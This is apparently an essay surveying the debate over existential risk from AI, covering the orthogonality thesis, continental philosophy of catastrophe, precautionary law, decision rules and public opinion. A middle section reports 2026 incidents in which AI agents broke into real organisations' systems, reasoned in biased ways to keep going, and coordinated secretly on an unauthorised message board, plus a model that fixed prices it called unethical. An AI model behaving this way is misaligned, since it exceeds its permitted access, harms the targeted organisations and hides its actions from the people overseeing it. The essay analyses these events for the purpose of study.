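Stuart Armstrong defends a slightly narrower thesis in *Arguing Orthogonality, published form*. He argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist. He also argues that people who can build a human-level AI could give it any of an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same is true of any superintelligence they might build, directly or through other machines.

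The orthogonality thesis has exceptions. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström distinguish a strong version of the thesis from a weak one. Under the strong version, almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in every environment. Under the weak version, each combination need only be possible in some environment. One of Häggström's examples shows why the strong version fails. A more powerful machine captures a paperclip maximiser, reads its code, and offers to maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips if the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, its captor will destroy every paperclip it finds. The maximiser changes its goal because doing so produces more paperclips.

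A more damaging complaint is that writers show hostile AI is possible and then treat it as likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a clever machine could have bad goals but objects to this step, which it calls a "switcheroo". The complaint is fair, because only evidence about how developers train machines can show which goals are likely, as the dispute between Dung and Thorstad made clear.

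*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects even the separation of intelligence from values and calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. It argues that organisms learn what they need to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence always comes with values. This is plausible for animals, but those values need not include concern for anyone else. A wasp that lays its eggs in a living caterpillar, for example, is doing what it needs to flourish. Language models also differ from organisms because developers, rather than the struggle to survive, determine what they learn.

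### Müller and Cannon's objection

The most precise objection comes from Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who were both at Eindhoven University of Technology. Müller knew the argument well, having surveyed experts' forecasts about AI together with Bostrom. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce it to two premises and a conclusion:

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
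2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about control concerns general intelligence, the full range of human mental abilities and more. The premise about goals concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. An argument that changes the meaning of a word between its premises is invalid.

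Müller and Cannon test the argument with a single meaning of "intelligence" throughout, trying each meaning in turn. If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks false, because people reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see this as a waste of a life, and a machine that far exceeds people at almost everything should also be able to reconsider its goals.

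If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, it is hard to see why people would lose control. Programs such as AlphaZero play Go better than any human and threaten nobody, because they consider nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to consider things outside the game and realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. A dangerous machine would need to think as broadly as the general. They ask why a machine that can work out that bribes and power supplies are relevant to winning would not also consider whether winning is worth so much.

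They conclude only that no one has given a sound argument for existential risk from superintelligence, and add that they may have missed one. They accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly.

### Häggström's reply

Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He argues that every mental ability he can think of serves some goal, so both premises can be about instrumental intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, and thinks it sometimes would, but he expects it to keep the goal in nearly every case. A machine whose goal is making paperclips needs a standard of "better" to decide whether preserving ecosystems is a better goal. While it deliberates, its only standard is the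 number of paperclips, and by that standard its existing goal is almost always better.

Häggström applies the same reasoning to thoughts that, according to Müller and Cannon, the standard argument arbitrarily assumes a Go machine cannot consider, such as the thought that killing all humans has negative utility. He replies that the machine can consider this thought as well as anyone can, but will reject it as false. To a machine that values only victories at Go, killing everyone has zero utility if the number of victories stays the same.

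This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, because thinking about means helps a machine reach its goal and questioning the goal usually does not. But the answer works only for a machine with a stable final goal that governs everything it does, and Häggström admits that assuming such a goal makes his reasoning somewhat circular. He doubts that people have final goals, and nobody has shown that language models have them.

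Dropping general intelligence from the argument may also avoid the dilemma. *Defining dangerous AI* (2025) argues that the usual concept of artificial general intelligence may not suit the systems that pose the danger, and proposes the term "power-intelligence" in its title. Dung's first premise similarly requires a machine to surpass people only in fields that confer power. A machine that excelled at hacking, strategy and persuasion would have enough breadth to act outside a single game such as Go, even with no talent for ethics. Müller and Cannon acknowledge that many degrees of intelligence may lie between the foot soldier's and the general's, and leave open whether engineers could build a machine in that range.

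### If some goals really are better

Müller and Cannon's objection is strongest if some goals are better than others regardless of what anyone wants. Häggström concedes that most of his reply would fail if three disputed doctrines all held: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that whoever knows them will act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

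*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the probability that moral truths exist at about 85%. If the other two doctrines each had a 50% chance of being true and all three were independent, the probability that all three are true would be 0.85 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 21%. Someone who accepted these figures should lower their estimate of the danger by about a fifth rather than dismiss it.

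Even a machine that followed the true morality might not spare people. If pleasure is the only good, a possibility Bostrom has considered, a perfectly moral machine might replace human beings with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments for regarding human extinction as the best outcome, though they do not adopt that view. Metzinger's benevolent machine reaches that view by thinking about suffering.

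### An agent that nobody can reason with

On Floridi's view, talk of machines reflecting seems misplaced. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, a notice for one of his lectures, describes AI systems as agents that act effectively and solve problems "without any understanding, intention, or genuine reasoning".

If he is right, Müller and Cannon lose their main reason for reassurance. They expect that a machine clever enough to be dangerous will also be clever enough to reconsider its actions, which a machine that does not reason cannot do. Nor could anyone shame it, appeal to its mercy or explain that it had misunderstood an instruction. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported a handful of incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more, so he reported the warning as a false alarm.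 He could do this because he understood what the signal was supposed to mean. An agent without that understanding might have performed its normal duties just as well but been much more dangerous that night.

Floridi's thesis is also reassuring in some ways. An agent that understands nothing doesn't hate humanity or want to rule it. It should also fail, as the missile does, when it meets something nobody prepared it for. But a lack of understanding protects people only as long as it limits what machines can do, and that protection weakens a little each time a machine does something that once seemed to require understanding.

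### AI proofs and what they show about ability

Mathematics long seemed an especially clear case of work that requires understanding. In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. By 2026 AI systems were solving major open problems.

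Floridi can reply that formal mathematics is an ideal envelope, since a program can check every step without knowing what a number is, and that people translated the Olympiad problems into formal language by hand. He can also cite William Thurston, a Fields Medalist, who argued in his 1994 essay "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics" that the real goal of mathematics is human understanding and that proving theorems is only part of the work.

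But if Floridi is right that such programs understand nothing, their lack of understanding is less reassuring. A machine that can prove hard theorems without understanding them may also be able to plan a cyberattack or design its successor without understanding those tasks. AI's success in mathematics is therefore strong evidence that machines without understanding need not remain limited. It is not evidence about what goals machines might have, because people chose the problems.

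### What agents did when tests went wrong

The incidents of 2026 provide more evidence about goals. In September Anthropic assessed four cases in which its models got into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfigured test had left them connected. Anthropic found that the models recklessly kept trying to complete the task even when this could do harm, and that they interpreted evidence in biased ways that justified carrying on. It found no concealment, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the task.

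Those who don't see machines as adversaries can find support here. Humans set the task and misconfigured the test. The models showed no sign of wanting power, and one stopped when it recognised that its surroundings were real.

Bostrom and Russell describe machines that do harm because it helps with a task, and these models did so on a small scale. Neither they nor others who argue from effects said that a machine had to want power for its own sake. The model that stopped may offer little reassurance, because it usually continued the attack when Anthropic re-ran the episode from different points.

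In July Anthropic said that the models had attacked real targets, apparently because they believed the targets were simulated. It later regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude "said it believed". A digital humanist would add that Claude had no beliefs to report. On either view, people cannot rely on a machine's own account of why it acts, which makes the machine harder to supervise.

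Agents at OpenAI used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate a several-day break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to *The Hugging Face Incident*, an explainer that draws on METR's work, about 700 of 1,206 recorded agents showed signs of having taken part. At least 20 asked themselves whether they should join in this or other cheating, and three considered warning a human, but METR found no evidence that any of them tried to.

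Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, repeat a description of these agents as secret "civilizations" that sought resources and investigated their own mortality. Their case does not require so strong a description. Agents that wanted nothing could still imitate human organisation they had learned from text, and Hugging Face would have been no safer from them.

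The incidents also bear on Müller and Cannon's expectation that clever machines will reconsider their goals. In the records, only a few of OpenAI's agents asked whether they should go on. Anthropic mentions a model that reasoned its way into fixing prices in a business exercise after describing price-fixing as unethical. Müller and Cannon had considered whether a machine might have moral insight without the motivation to act on it, and thought that anyone relying on this idea would have a lot to explain. Testers have now seen something like it, at least in what models write.

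Müller and Cannon could answer that these models are not yet generally intelligent and that more capable ones will reflect better. There is some evidence of improvement. In a simulated version of one incident, the worst of Anthropic's models took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. But Anthropic suspects that changes in training explain why biased reasoning has declined. If so, the newer models behave better because people trained them to, which fits the orthogonality thesis. The comparison cannot show whether greater ability also helped, because ability and training changed together.

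### Why the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) judged the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment to be low. It supported this judgment with eight claims, which covered such things as hidden capabilities, undetected misalignment and safeguards, but not understanding or consciousness.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but because of the models' limited capabilities more than safeguards or alignment training. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

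Given this, people who fear a takeover should accept that the models of summer 2026 were probably unable to carry one out, and their critics that this reassurance depends on limits companies are spending heavily to remove. In November, METR again found the catastrophic risk low in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. A judgement that the risk is low because capabilities are limited therefore has to be updated often, using tests that are becoming less reliable.

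### What would change each side's mind

People who think a machine without a mind cannot be dangerous should reconsider if an agent, in an environment that nobody had set up for it, kept hold of something for weeks while its operators tried one tactic after another to take it back. Anthropic's incidents do not meet this standard because the company discovered them only afterwards, so nobody was trying to stop the models at the time. An agent that overcame such resistance would have no weakness like the missile's inability to recognise a flare. Floridi might still be right that it understood nothing, but that would no longer be a reason not to fear it.

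Those who think effective pursuit of a goal is enough to make a machine dangerous would have reason to reconsider if greater ability brought better goals without anyone training for them. A laboratory could test this in a sealed environment by training a series of increasingly capable models to pursue the same narrow, harmful goal, then giving each one time to deliberate. If the more capable models reliably abandoned the goal, even with no sign that anyone was watching, Müller and Cannon would have good evidence that intelligence tends to correct bad goals. If those models only became better at pursuing it, Müller and Cannon would have to explain why still greater intelligence should change that.

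## How to act on a catastrophe whose probability nobody can measure

Experiments on whether clever machines correct their own bad goals could take years, and governments have to decide before then what companies may build. Long before anyone worried much about AI, the continental philosophers Günther Anders, Hans Jonas and Jean-Pierre Dupuy asked how people should act when their own technology might end human history and nobody can calculate the odds.

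### Anders and the limits of imagination

Anders (1902–1992) was a German Jewish philosopher who fled Hitler and later settled in Vienna. He thought that a new age had begun on 6 August 1945, when the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. In the first volume of *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of the Human", 1956), he describes a "Promethean gap" between people and the things they make, which grows wider every day. He argues that production seems to have no limit, while imagination, feeling and responsibility do. For example, people can build a hydrogen bomb but cannot picture what it would do, and they can bomb hundreds of thousands of people but cannot mourn them.

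Anders's example is an American bomber pilot who tried after the war to grasp what he had done, failed, and retreated to a monastery. A year later newspapers quoted him as saying, "I still don't get it." Anders later corresponded for years with Claude Eatherly, who had flown in support of the Hiroshima mission.

On this account, a catastrophe can happen without anyone intending harm. Political leaders have the same limited imagination as everyone else, so "they too are fundamentally incompetent", as Anders wrote in a 1957 essay quoted by the website Aphelis. He wanted people to force themselves to stretch their imaginations. "Have the courage to be afraid," he told readers, according to The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024).

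Anders also defended exaggeration as a method. He argued that some things are invisible until someone enlarges them, as a microscope does. But nobody can check an exaggerated picture of the future the way a scientist can check what a microscope shows. The Promethean gap explains why people might ignore a real danger, but it doesn't help them tell a real danger from an imaginary one, so it can't establish that someone who doesn't fear superintelligence lacks imagination.

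### Jonas and the bad prognosis

Jonas (1903–1993), who had studied with Anders at Marburg, proposed a method he called the "heuristics of fear" in *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979), published in English as *The Imperative of Responsibility*. Because modern technology affects people who are not yet born, in ways nobody has experienced, he proposed that people deliberately imagine the worst to find out what they value. The imagined disaster does not have to be likely. For example, a reader who pictures a comfortable world governed by machines may discover that she would mind losing self-government even if nobody suffered.

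Jonas then adds a rule for decisions. When a technology might end humanity's existence, or destroy what makes a life human, the bad prognosis takes precedence over the good one. He gives three main reasons:

- Evolution takes small steps and can survive its mistakes. Technology takes huge ones and gives up "the vital advantages of nature's 'playing safe'", in a passage that TheCollector quotes.
- A technology gains momentum once people depend on it, so they are freest to choose at the beginning.
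- People may gamble with their own lives, but nobody has the right to gamble with the existence of everyone.

He makes an exception for a leader who risks everything to save people from destruction, but not to improve a tolerable life. Most of what AI companies promise, such as faster growth, doesn't qualify, because humanity would survive without it. A company that said AI was needed to stop a man-made plague could appeal to the exception.

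It is hard to decide which prognoses should count under Jonas's rule. Anyone can invent a story in which a new vaccine ends the world, and if every such story took precedence, the rule would forbid almost everything. Jonas wanted a science of long-range forecasting to supply the prognoses, but he did not specify how well supported they had to be.

### Dupuy's fated disaster

Dupuy, a French philosopher who taught at the École Polytechnique and Stanford, published *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* ("For an Enlightened Doomsaying") in 2002. He thinks people fail to prevent disasters mainly because they do not believe what they know. In a talk at Stanford in 2005, he cited the philosopher Henri Bergson. Until August 1914, war with Germany had seemed to Bergson "at one and the same time as probable and as impossible". Once it broke out, he was struck by how naturally it had become real. But if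 people prevent a disaster, it still seems impossible, so their effort looks wasted.

In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, Dupuy retells a story by Anders. Noah has warned of the flood for years, but nobody listens. He dresses in mourning and tells a crowd that he is grieving for them because they died tomorrow. That evening, a carpenter comes to his door and offers to help build an ark so that his prophecy "may become false".

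Dupuy wants people to do what Noah did, which is to treat the disaster as a fixed part of the future and look back on the present from after it. He calls this way of thinking "projected time". In ordinary thinking, which he calls "occurring time", the future branches like a decision tree. The proposal leads to a paradox:

1. To take the disaster seriously, people must believe that it is going to happen.
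2. If they believe this, they will act to prevent it.
3. If they succeed, it does not happen, so what they believed was false.
4. If the future is fixed, an event that never happens was never possible, so there was nothing to prevent.

A warning creates no paradox in occurring time, because it only describes what will happen if nobody acts. But Dupuy thinks people don't believe such warnings.

He answers that the fixed future contains the disaster as an accident, with a very small probability that he calls ε (epsilon). Fear of the disaster then prevents it with a probability of 1 − ε. If ε were zero, the disaster would disappear from the future, and so would the fear that prevents it. In nuclear deterrence, for example, leaders avoid a crisis partly because they can't rule out a war that nobody intends.

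Dupuy's psychology is more convincing than his metaphysics. Project teams already hold "premortems", in which they assume their project has failed and explain why, and this works without anyone believing in fate. It is also unclear why people who ignore a small probability in occurring time would respond to ε in projected time. Dupuy's method, like Anders's, does not show which disaster to treat as fated. A government could imagine itself after an AI takeover, or after a plague that a better AI would have stopped.

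### What they thought about computers

All three men thought about computers, but they did not expect a machine to turn against people. Anders saw a person standing in front of a "computing machine" as a perfect surrealist picture, because the two did not belong together. Such a person feels that the machine "half gives him the creeps and half puts him to shame", in a translation on the blog Desperado Philosophy. *On the Soul and Its Discontents*, published by Political Theology, recounts Anders's claim that the US government took strategic decisions in the Korean War away from General Douglas MacArthur and gave them to an "electronic brain".

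Jonas had a stronger reason to ignore the idea of a takeover. In the 1950s he criticised cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. He argued that a torpedo that steers towards a ship has no purpose of its own, because only living things, which must keep themselves alive, have purposes. Markus Gabriel later argued much the same. Jonas's rule about catastrophe, the most useful continental one, does not depend on this view, since it applies to any technology that might end humanity.

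Dupuy, who wrote a history of cybernetics, came closest to the current worry about AI in *Living with Uncertainty*, a 2004 paper on nanotechnology written with Alexei Grinbaum. They recall the mathematician John von Neumann's prediction that the builders of automata would soon be as helpless before their creations as people are before complex natural phenomena. They add that engineers of the future will know they have succeeded when their creations surprise them. This fairly describes how companies now discover what a language model can do. Dupuy later turned mostly to other dangers. In *Ce ne sera pas un bang, mais un long gémissement* (2022), he fears a slow descent into misery under climate change more than a sudden end. At a Catholic conference in 2024, he spoke about nuclear weapons.

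Other writers have begun to connect Anders with AI. *Günther Anders in Silicon Valley* (2019) applies the Promethean gap to the AI industry and warns of moral atrophy. Political Theology's *Technological Totalitarianism* applies it to today's companies, and warns that people will measure themselves by machines and stop taking responsibility for what they do. Only Compact's *Günther Anders, the Philosopher at the End of the World* starts from the warnings of extinction. It suggests that an engineer might give no more thought to releasing a model that turns against its creator than a pilot gives to a routine flight. A few philosophers have also used Jonas to defend the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants governments to stop AI development.

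Part of the delay is due to language, since English translations of Anders's main work and of Dupuy's 2002 book appeared only in the 2020s. But Jonas's work has been available in English since 1984, so researchers could have used it. In a Cambridge dissertation, Hecker argues that scholars of existential risk sidelined Anders, Arendt and Martin Heidegger even though they cannot avoid the questions those philosophers raised.

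### The precautionary principle in European law

People often credit Jonas's ideas with inspiring the precautionary principle, but European lawmakers adopted a much milder rule than his. Origgi (2014) traces the principle to German debates about ecology in the 1960s. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 made it a basis of EU environmental policy without defining it. Dupuy criticises a definition that he attributes to that treaty, but the wording he quotes comes from a French law of 1995. Under that law, a lack of certainty must not delay "effective and proportionate" measures at an "economically acceptable cost".

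The European Commission explained how it would apply the principle in a communication of February 2000. Officials first need a scientific evaluation that identifies a possible danger but cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. Any measure they then take should be:

- proportionate to the level of protection they have chosen
- consistent with measures in similar cases, and free of discrimination
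- based on a comparison of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting
- open to review as new evidence appears

The Commission accepted that a total ban is sometimes the only possible response, but warned against aiming for zero risk. In a 2002 case about antibiotics in animal feed, the EU's Court of First Instance ruled that authorities may not act on a purely hypothetical risk.

These limits matter for superintelligence. In 2016 an official would have had trouble showing that loss of control was more than a conjecture. By 2026 companies had documented AI agents breaking into real systems, which is evidence of danger but not of extinction. Even with this evidence, proportionality would favour tests and reporting duties before a ban. The AI Act follows that pattern by grading its duties by risk.

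Dupuy argues that the precautionary principle is incoherent because nobody can know which measure is proportionate to a danger of unknown size. He also objects that the principle assumes research will resolve the uncertainty. Some systems have tipping points that give no warning, and sometimes researchers learn only that they understood less than they had thought. This is a fair criticism of the theory. In practice, officials can still start with the cheapest measures, but that approach fails if those measures do not work and the first failure leaves no chance to try others.

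The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that every choice carries some risk, including the choice to regulate, so a principle that forbids risk forbids everything. Origgi replies that Sunstein misunderstands the principle's purpose, and defends the principle as an ethical commitment to the future.

### Continue or pause

An example with invented payoffs shows how far the rules differ. Suppose a government must either let companies keep training ever more powerful models or make them pause for ten years.

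| Choice | If the next models are safe | If the next models would cause extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | −10,000 |
| Pause | 60 | 60 |

A pause costs 40 units of benefit if the models are safe, and for now it is assumed to be free of danger. If p is the probability that the models would cause extinction, the expected value of continuing is:

(1 − p) × 100 + p × (−10,000)

If the probability of catastrophe is 0.1%, the expected value of continuing is 99.9 − 10 = 89.9. That is more than the value of pausing, which is 60, so the government should continue. At 5%, the expected value of continuing is 95 − 500 = −405, so the government should pause. The two choices are equally good at about 0.4%.

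Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of continuing is −10,000 and the worst outcome of pausing is 60, so maximin recommends a pause even if the probability of catastrophe is one in a billion. Jonas also recommends a pause at both probabilities, provided the prognosis is serious, because the government would be risking humanity's existence for a gain of 40.

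Maximin and Jonas's rule lead to different decisions when humanity is not at stake. Suppose the worst outcome is a terrible accident that humanity survives, valued at −1,000. Under maximin, we should still pause, but Jonas's rule no longer applies, and he would leave the decision to ordinary judgement.

| Rule | Extinction, 0.1% | Extinction, 5% | Survivable accident, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Continue (89.9 against 60) | Pause (−405 against 60) | Continue (98.9 against 60) |
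| Maximin | Pause | Pause | Pause |
| Jonas | Pause | Pause | No special rule |

Suppose the pause is dangerous too, because without better AI there is a 0.2% chance that a man-made plague kills everyone. Maximin doesn't settle the choice, since the worst outcome is the same either way. Jonas faces a bad prognosis on both sides, and could permit the government to continue developing AI as a rescue from the plague only if the plague is the greater danger. It is if the risk from AI is 0.1%, but not if that risk is 5%. The example illustrates Sunstein's objection, because it shows that Jonas can do without probabilities only when one of the options is safe.

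Expected value has a weakness too, because two honest officials could use the same formula and reach opposite decisions. If extinction counts as −1,000,000, which is no less reasonable than −10,000, the break-even probability falls from 0.4% to 0.004%, and the government should pause even if the probability of extinction is 0.1%. That probability is just as uncertain. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for estimating it. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), experts' figures run from 0% for Yann LeCun to almost 100% for Yudkowsky. As of March 2026, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, and they attribute about three of those five percentage points to AI.

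Dupuy would reject the calculation. If two thirds of the balls in an urn are black, someone drawing a ball should bet on black, and the bet was right even if the ball turns out to be white. But people judge a drunk driver who kills a child more harshly than one who gets home by luck. Dupuy thinks humanity's gamble with technology is like the drunk driver's, so only the outcome will show whether it was justified. This explains why having made a good bet would be no comfort after a disaster. But it gives a government little help in deciding what to do beforehand, and nobody would be left to judge the outcome after extinction.

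### Nordmann on "if and then"

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher in Darmstadt, thinks the mistake comes before anyone picks a decision rule. In "If and Then" (2007), he criticised ethicists of nanotechnology for letting an imagined future displace the problems of the present. They begin with a possibility, such as brain implants that let people control computers by thought, and then describe a consequence that seems to demand attention now, such as unequal access to the implants. By the end they have dropped the "if". Nordmann calls this a "radical foreshortening of the conditional", a phrase that Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) apply to predictions of AI catastrophe.

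The mistake Nordmann describes is easy to make with AI. Suppose someone argues that if a machine could improve itself without limit, it might disempower humanity, so governments must prepare. A minister who acts on that conclusion without asking whether a machine could improve itself without limit has made the mistake. Jonas's rule encourages it by letting a prognosis settle a present decision. His heuristics of fear does not, because people can learn what they value by imagining a disaster without believing that it will happen.

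Nordmann's criticism applies less to writers who make the "if" explicit, as Leonard Dung does with his five premises. The "if" is also less remote than it was for nanotechnology ethicists, because several of the world's richest companies are trying to make it true.

### A review of 81 papers

Bareis works at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland, and Ackerl and Heil at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. In a project funded by the German research ministry, they looked for the assumptions behind academic predictions of AI catastrophe. On 27 September 2024 they searched the databases Scopus and Web of Science for terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". They found 233 entries, removed 45 duplicates, and kept 110 papers based on their abstracts. At least two of the three then read each paper, and they kept 81.

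They report four main problems:

- Many papers define AI by comparing it with people, and treat success in games and benchmarks as evidence of general ability.
- A considerable proportion tie loss of control to consciousness, sentience or a will, usually without showing how a machine could acquire them.
- Calculations of dates and probabilities are widespread, and give guesses an air of precision.
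- Almost none discuss what AI development depends on, such as chips, money, politics and the companies that own the infrastructure.

Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries", problems that would be nice to have compared with real ones, than to plausible risks that policymakers should prioritize. They want analysts to ask how plausible a scenario is, given how AI is embedded in society now, instead of starting from the greatest possible harm. Their questions for judging this include whether the evidence of progress is confined to closed games and tests, whether the argument switches from AI to general intelligence, who owns the systems, and whether the writer gains from the attention.

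Some people who worry about extinction share part of the complaint. *Solving the Right Problem*, a paper by the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, says that the field lacks a consolidated overview of how AI could cause a catastrophe.

The review is weaker as evidence about the danger itself. Its search terms favour papers that use dramatic language, and its databases leave out many preprints and company reports, where much of the technical work appears. Bareis and colleagues concede that their sample doesn't cover every view, but the missing views they mention are those of critics. They describe most of the faults with words like "many" instead of counts, so readers cannot tell how common those faults are.

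A danger does not become implausible because people describe it badly or argue for it weakly. In his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), H. G. Wells described atomic bombs that go on exploding for days. He got the physics wrong and left out the engineering, but atomic bombs were possible. Plenty of other speculative novels described things that never happened, so his example does not show that speculation is reliable.

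Weak papers can still count as evidence if a real danger would have produced better ones. Suppose a reader starts with a 5% probability of catastrophe. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the literature would be this poor if the danger were real, and a 90% chance if it were not. Her new estimate is:

(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 3.4%

So the review might reasonably lower her estimate by about a third. In the example with invented payoffs and a safe pause, 3.4% is still more than eight times the probability above which pausing has the higher expected value.

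Nordmann complains that writers forget how uncertain the "if" is. One remedy is to put a number on it, but Bareis and colleagues distrust that practice and prefer to place scenarios on a spectrum of plausibility. This avoids false precision, but the spectrum is still a rough scale of probability, and an official who uses it has to decide how plausible a scenario must be to justify action. *Why They Disagree* (2025) attributes part of the dispute over whether precaution is premature or overdue to such differences in the standard of evidence.

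The answers to their questions can also change. They finished their search almost two years before AI agents broke into real companies' systems, so the evidence of what AI can do no longer comes only from closed games and tests. Anyone asking their question about infrastructure would now find enormous spending on chips and data centres, and limits on both. An official who judges a disaster moderately plausible still has to know how much harm it could do at worst before choosing whether to continue or pause.

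## How far Europe differs from the English-speaking world, and why

In surveys, the British and Americans take a darker view of AI than most continental Europeans, but they are hardly more likely to expect it to cause human extinction. This only partly supports the usual picture, in which continental Europeans doubt that AI could end humanity while the British and Americans worry about it.

### What people tell pollsters

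In August 2025 the polling firm YouGov asked people in nine Western countries whether AI would bring more benefits or more drawbacks. The first two columns of the table come from a paper on that survey by English, Posthofen and colleagues. The last column comes from GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) and covers only Generation Z, the youngest adults.

| Country | More benefits | More drawbacks | Generation Z who call AI's dangers "very serious" |
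|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25% | 36% | 40% |
| Britain | 28% | 31% | 30% |
| France | 31% | 27% | 18% |
| Germany | 35% | 24% | 24% |
| Italy | 36% | 22% | 13% |

The British and Americans are gloomier on both questions, but the countries do not form two blocs. On the balance of benefits and drawbacks, France is as close to Britain as it is to Germany. Young Poles, at 31%, are slightly more alarmed than young Britons. Later in 2025, the French were more pessimistic than the British or the Americans about AI's effect on the economy.

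How worried Italians appear about AI depends heavily on the question. Young Italians are among the least alarmed in GlobeScan's 33 countries. But in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of adults of all ages, about half of Italians were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, about the same share as in the United States. People can expect a technology to do more good than harm and still be uneasy about it.

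None of these questions is about extinction. YouGov did ask what might cause it, letting people choose up to three answers from a list. In each country, between 9% and 16% chose robots or AI. The average was 13%, one point below the death of the bees and far below nuclear war, at 61%. The narrow range suggests that English speakers were not much more afraid of AI than Europeans. But the question ranked dangers without measuring how likely people thought they were, so someone who seriously feared AI could still have picked three others. The survey also took place before the break-ins by AI agents in 2026.

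The British are also pessimistic about AI's other effects, especially on work. In YouGov's polling, the share of people who saw a good effect on job security minus the share who saw a bad one was −56 in Britain and +6 in Italy. The magazine Social Europe reports a similar gap in a poll of nearly 14,000 people by the firm Mandate. Half of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% of continental Europeans. But many continental Europeans gave a neutral answer or did not know, including 45% of Italians, 44% of the French and 41% of Germans.

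Fear does not explain why Europe has the stricter law. According to English and colleagues, 78% of Britons and 71% of Americans think effective regulation matters more than free development, while only 59% of Germans do. Germans may ask for less regulation because they believe they already have it. Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), reports that a median of 53% across 25 countries trust the European Union to regulate AI effectively, against 37% for the United States. Only 31% of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly.

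### Who signs and who scoffs

The signatures on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which warns of extinction, are limited evidence of a divide. The center put company heads and famous researchers first, so the top of the list mostly reflects where the large laboratories are. The center gives no totals by country for the hundreds of other signatories. The first 50 names include one person at a French institution, the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis in Grenoble, and nobody at a German or Italian one. Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament chief, is German but signed from an institute in Vienna. Four of the 50 worked at Chinese institutions and at least five in Britain.

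The Future of Life Institute's 2025 appeal against superintelligence, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, is even weaker evidence of how Europe differs from the English-speaking world, because the institute didn't break down its signature totals by country. The statement had 71,390 signatures at one point, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, and the institute later gave a total of 134,015. The Italian friar Paolo Benanti signed it, but one signature doesn't show what Italians in general think.

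Many of the best-known sceptics work in the United States, including Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who helped write the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who also works there, called existential risk from AI "just science fiction" in a 2023 debate. Meredith Whittaker, the American who runs the messaging service Signal, called the risk a "ghost story".

The sceptics' arguments are not especially European either. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that AI depends on people for its chips, cables and power stations, much as people depend on plants for oxygen, so a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity. They accept that extinction is possible, but expect the slow automation of mines and factories to give people many chances to intervene. Markus Gabriel made almost the same point about dependence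 in Bonn, but three of the paper's four writers belong to Mila, the Montreal institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, and the fourth is a vice president at Google.

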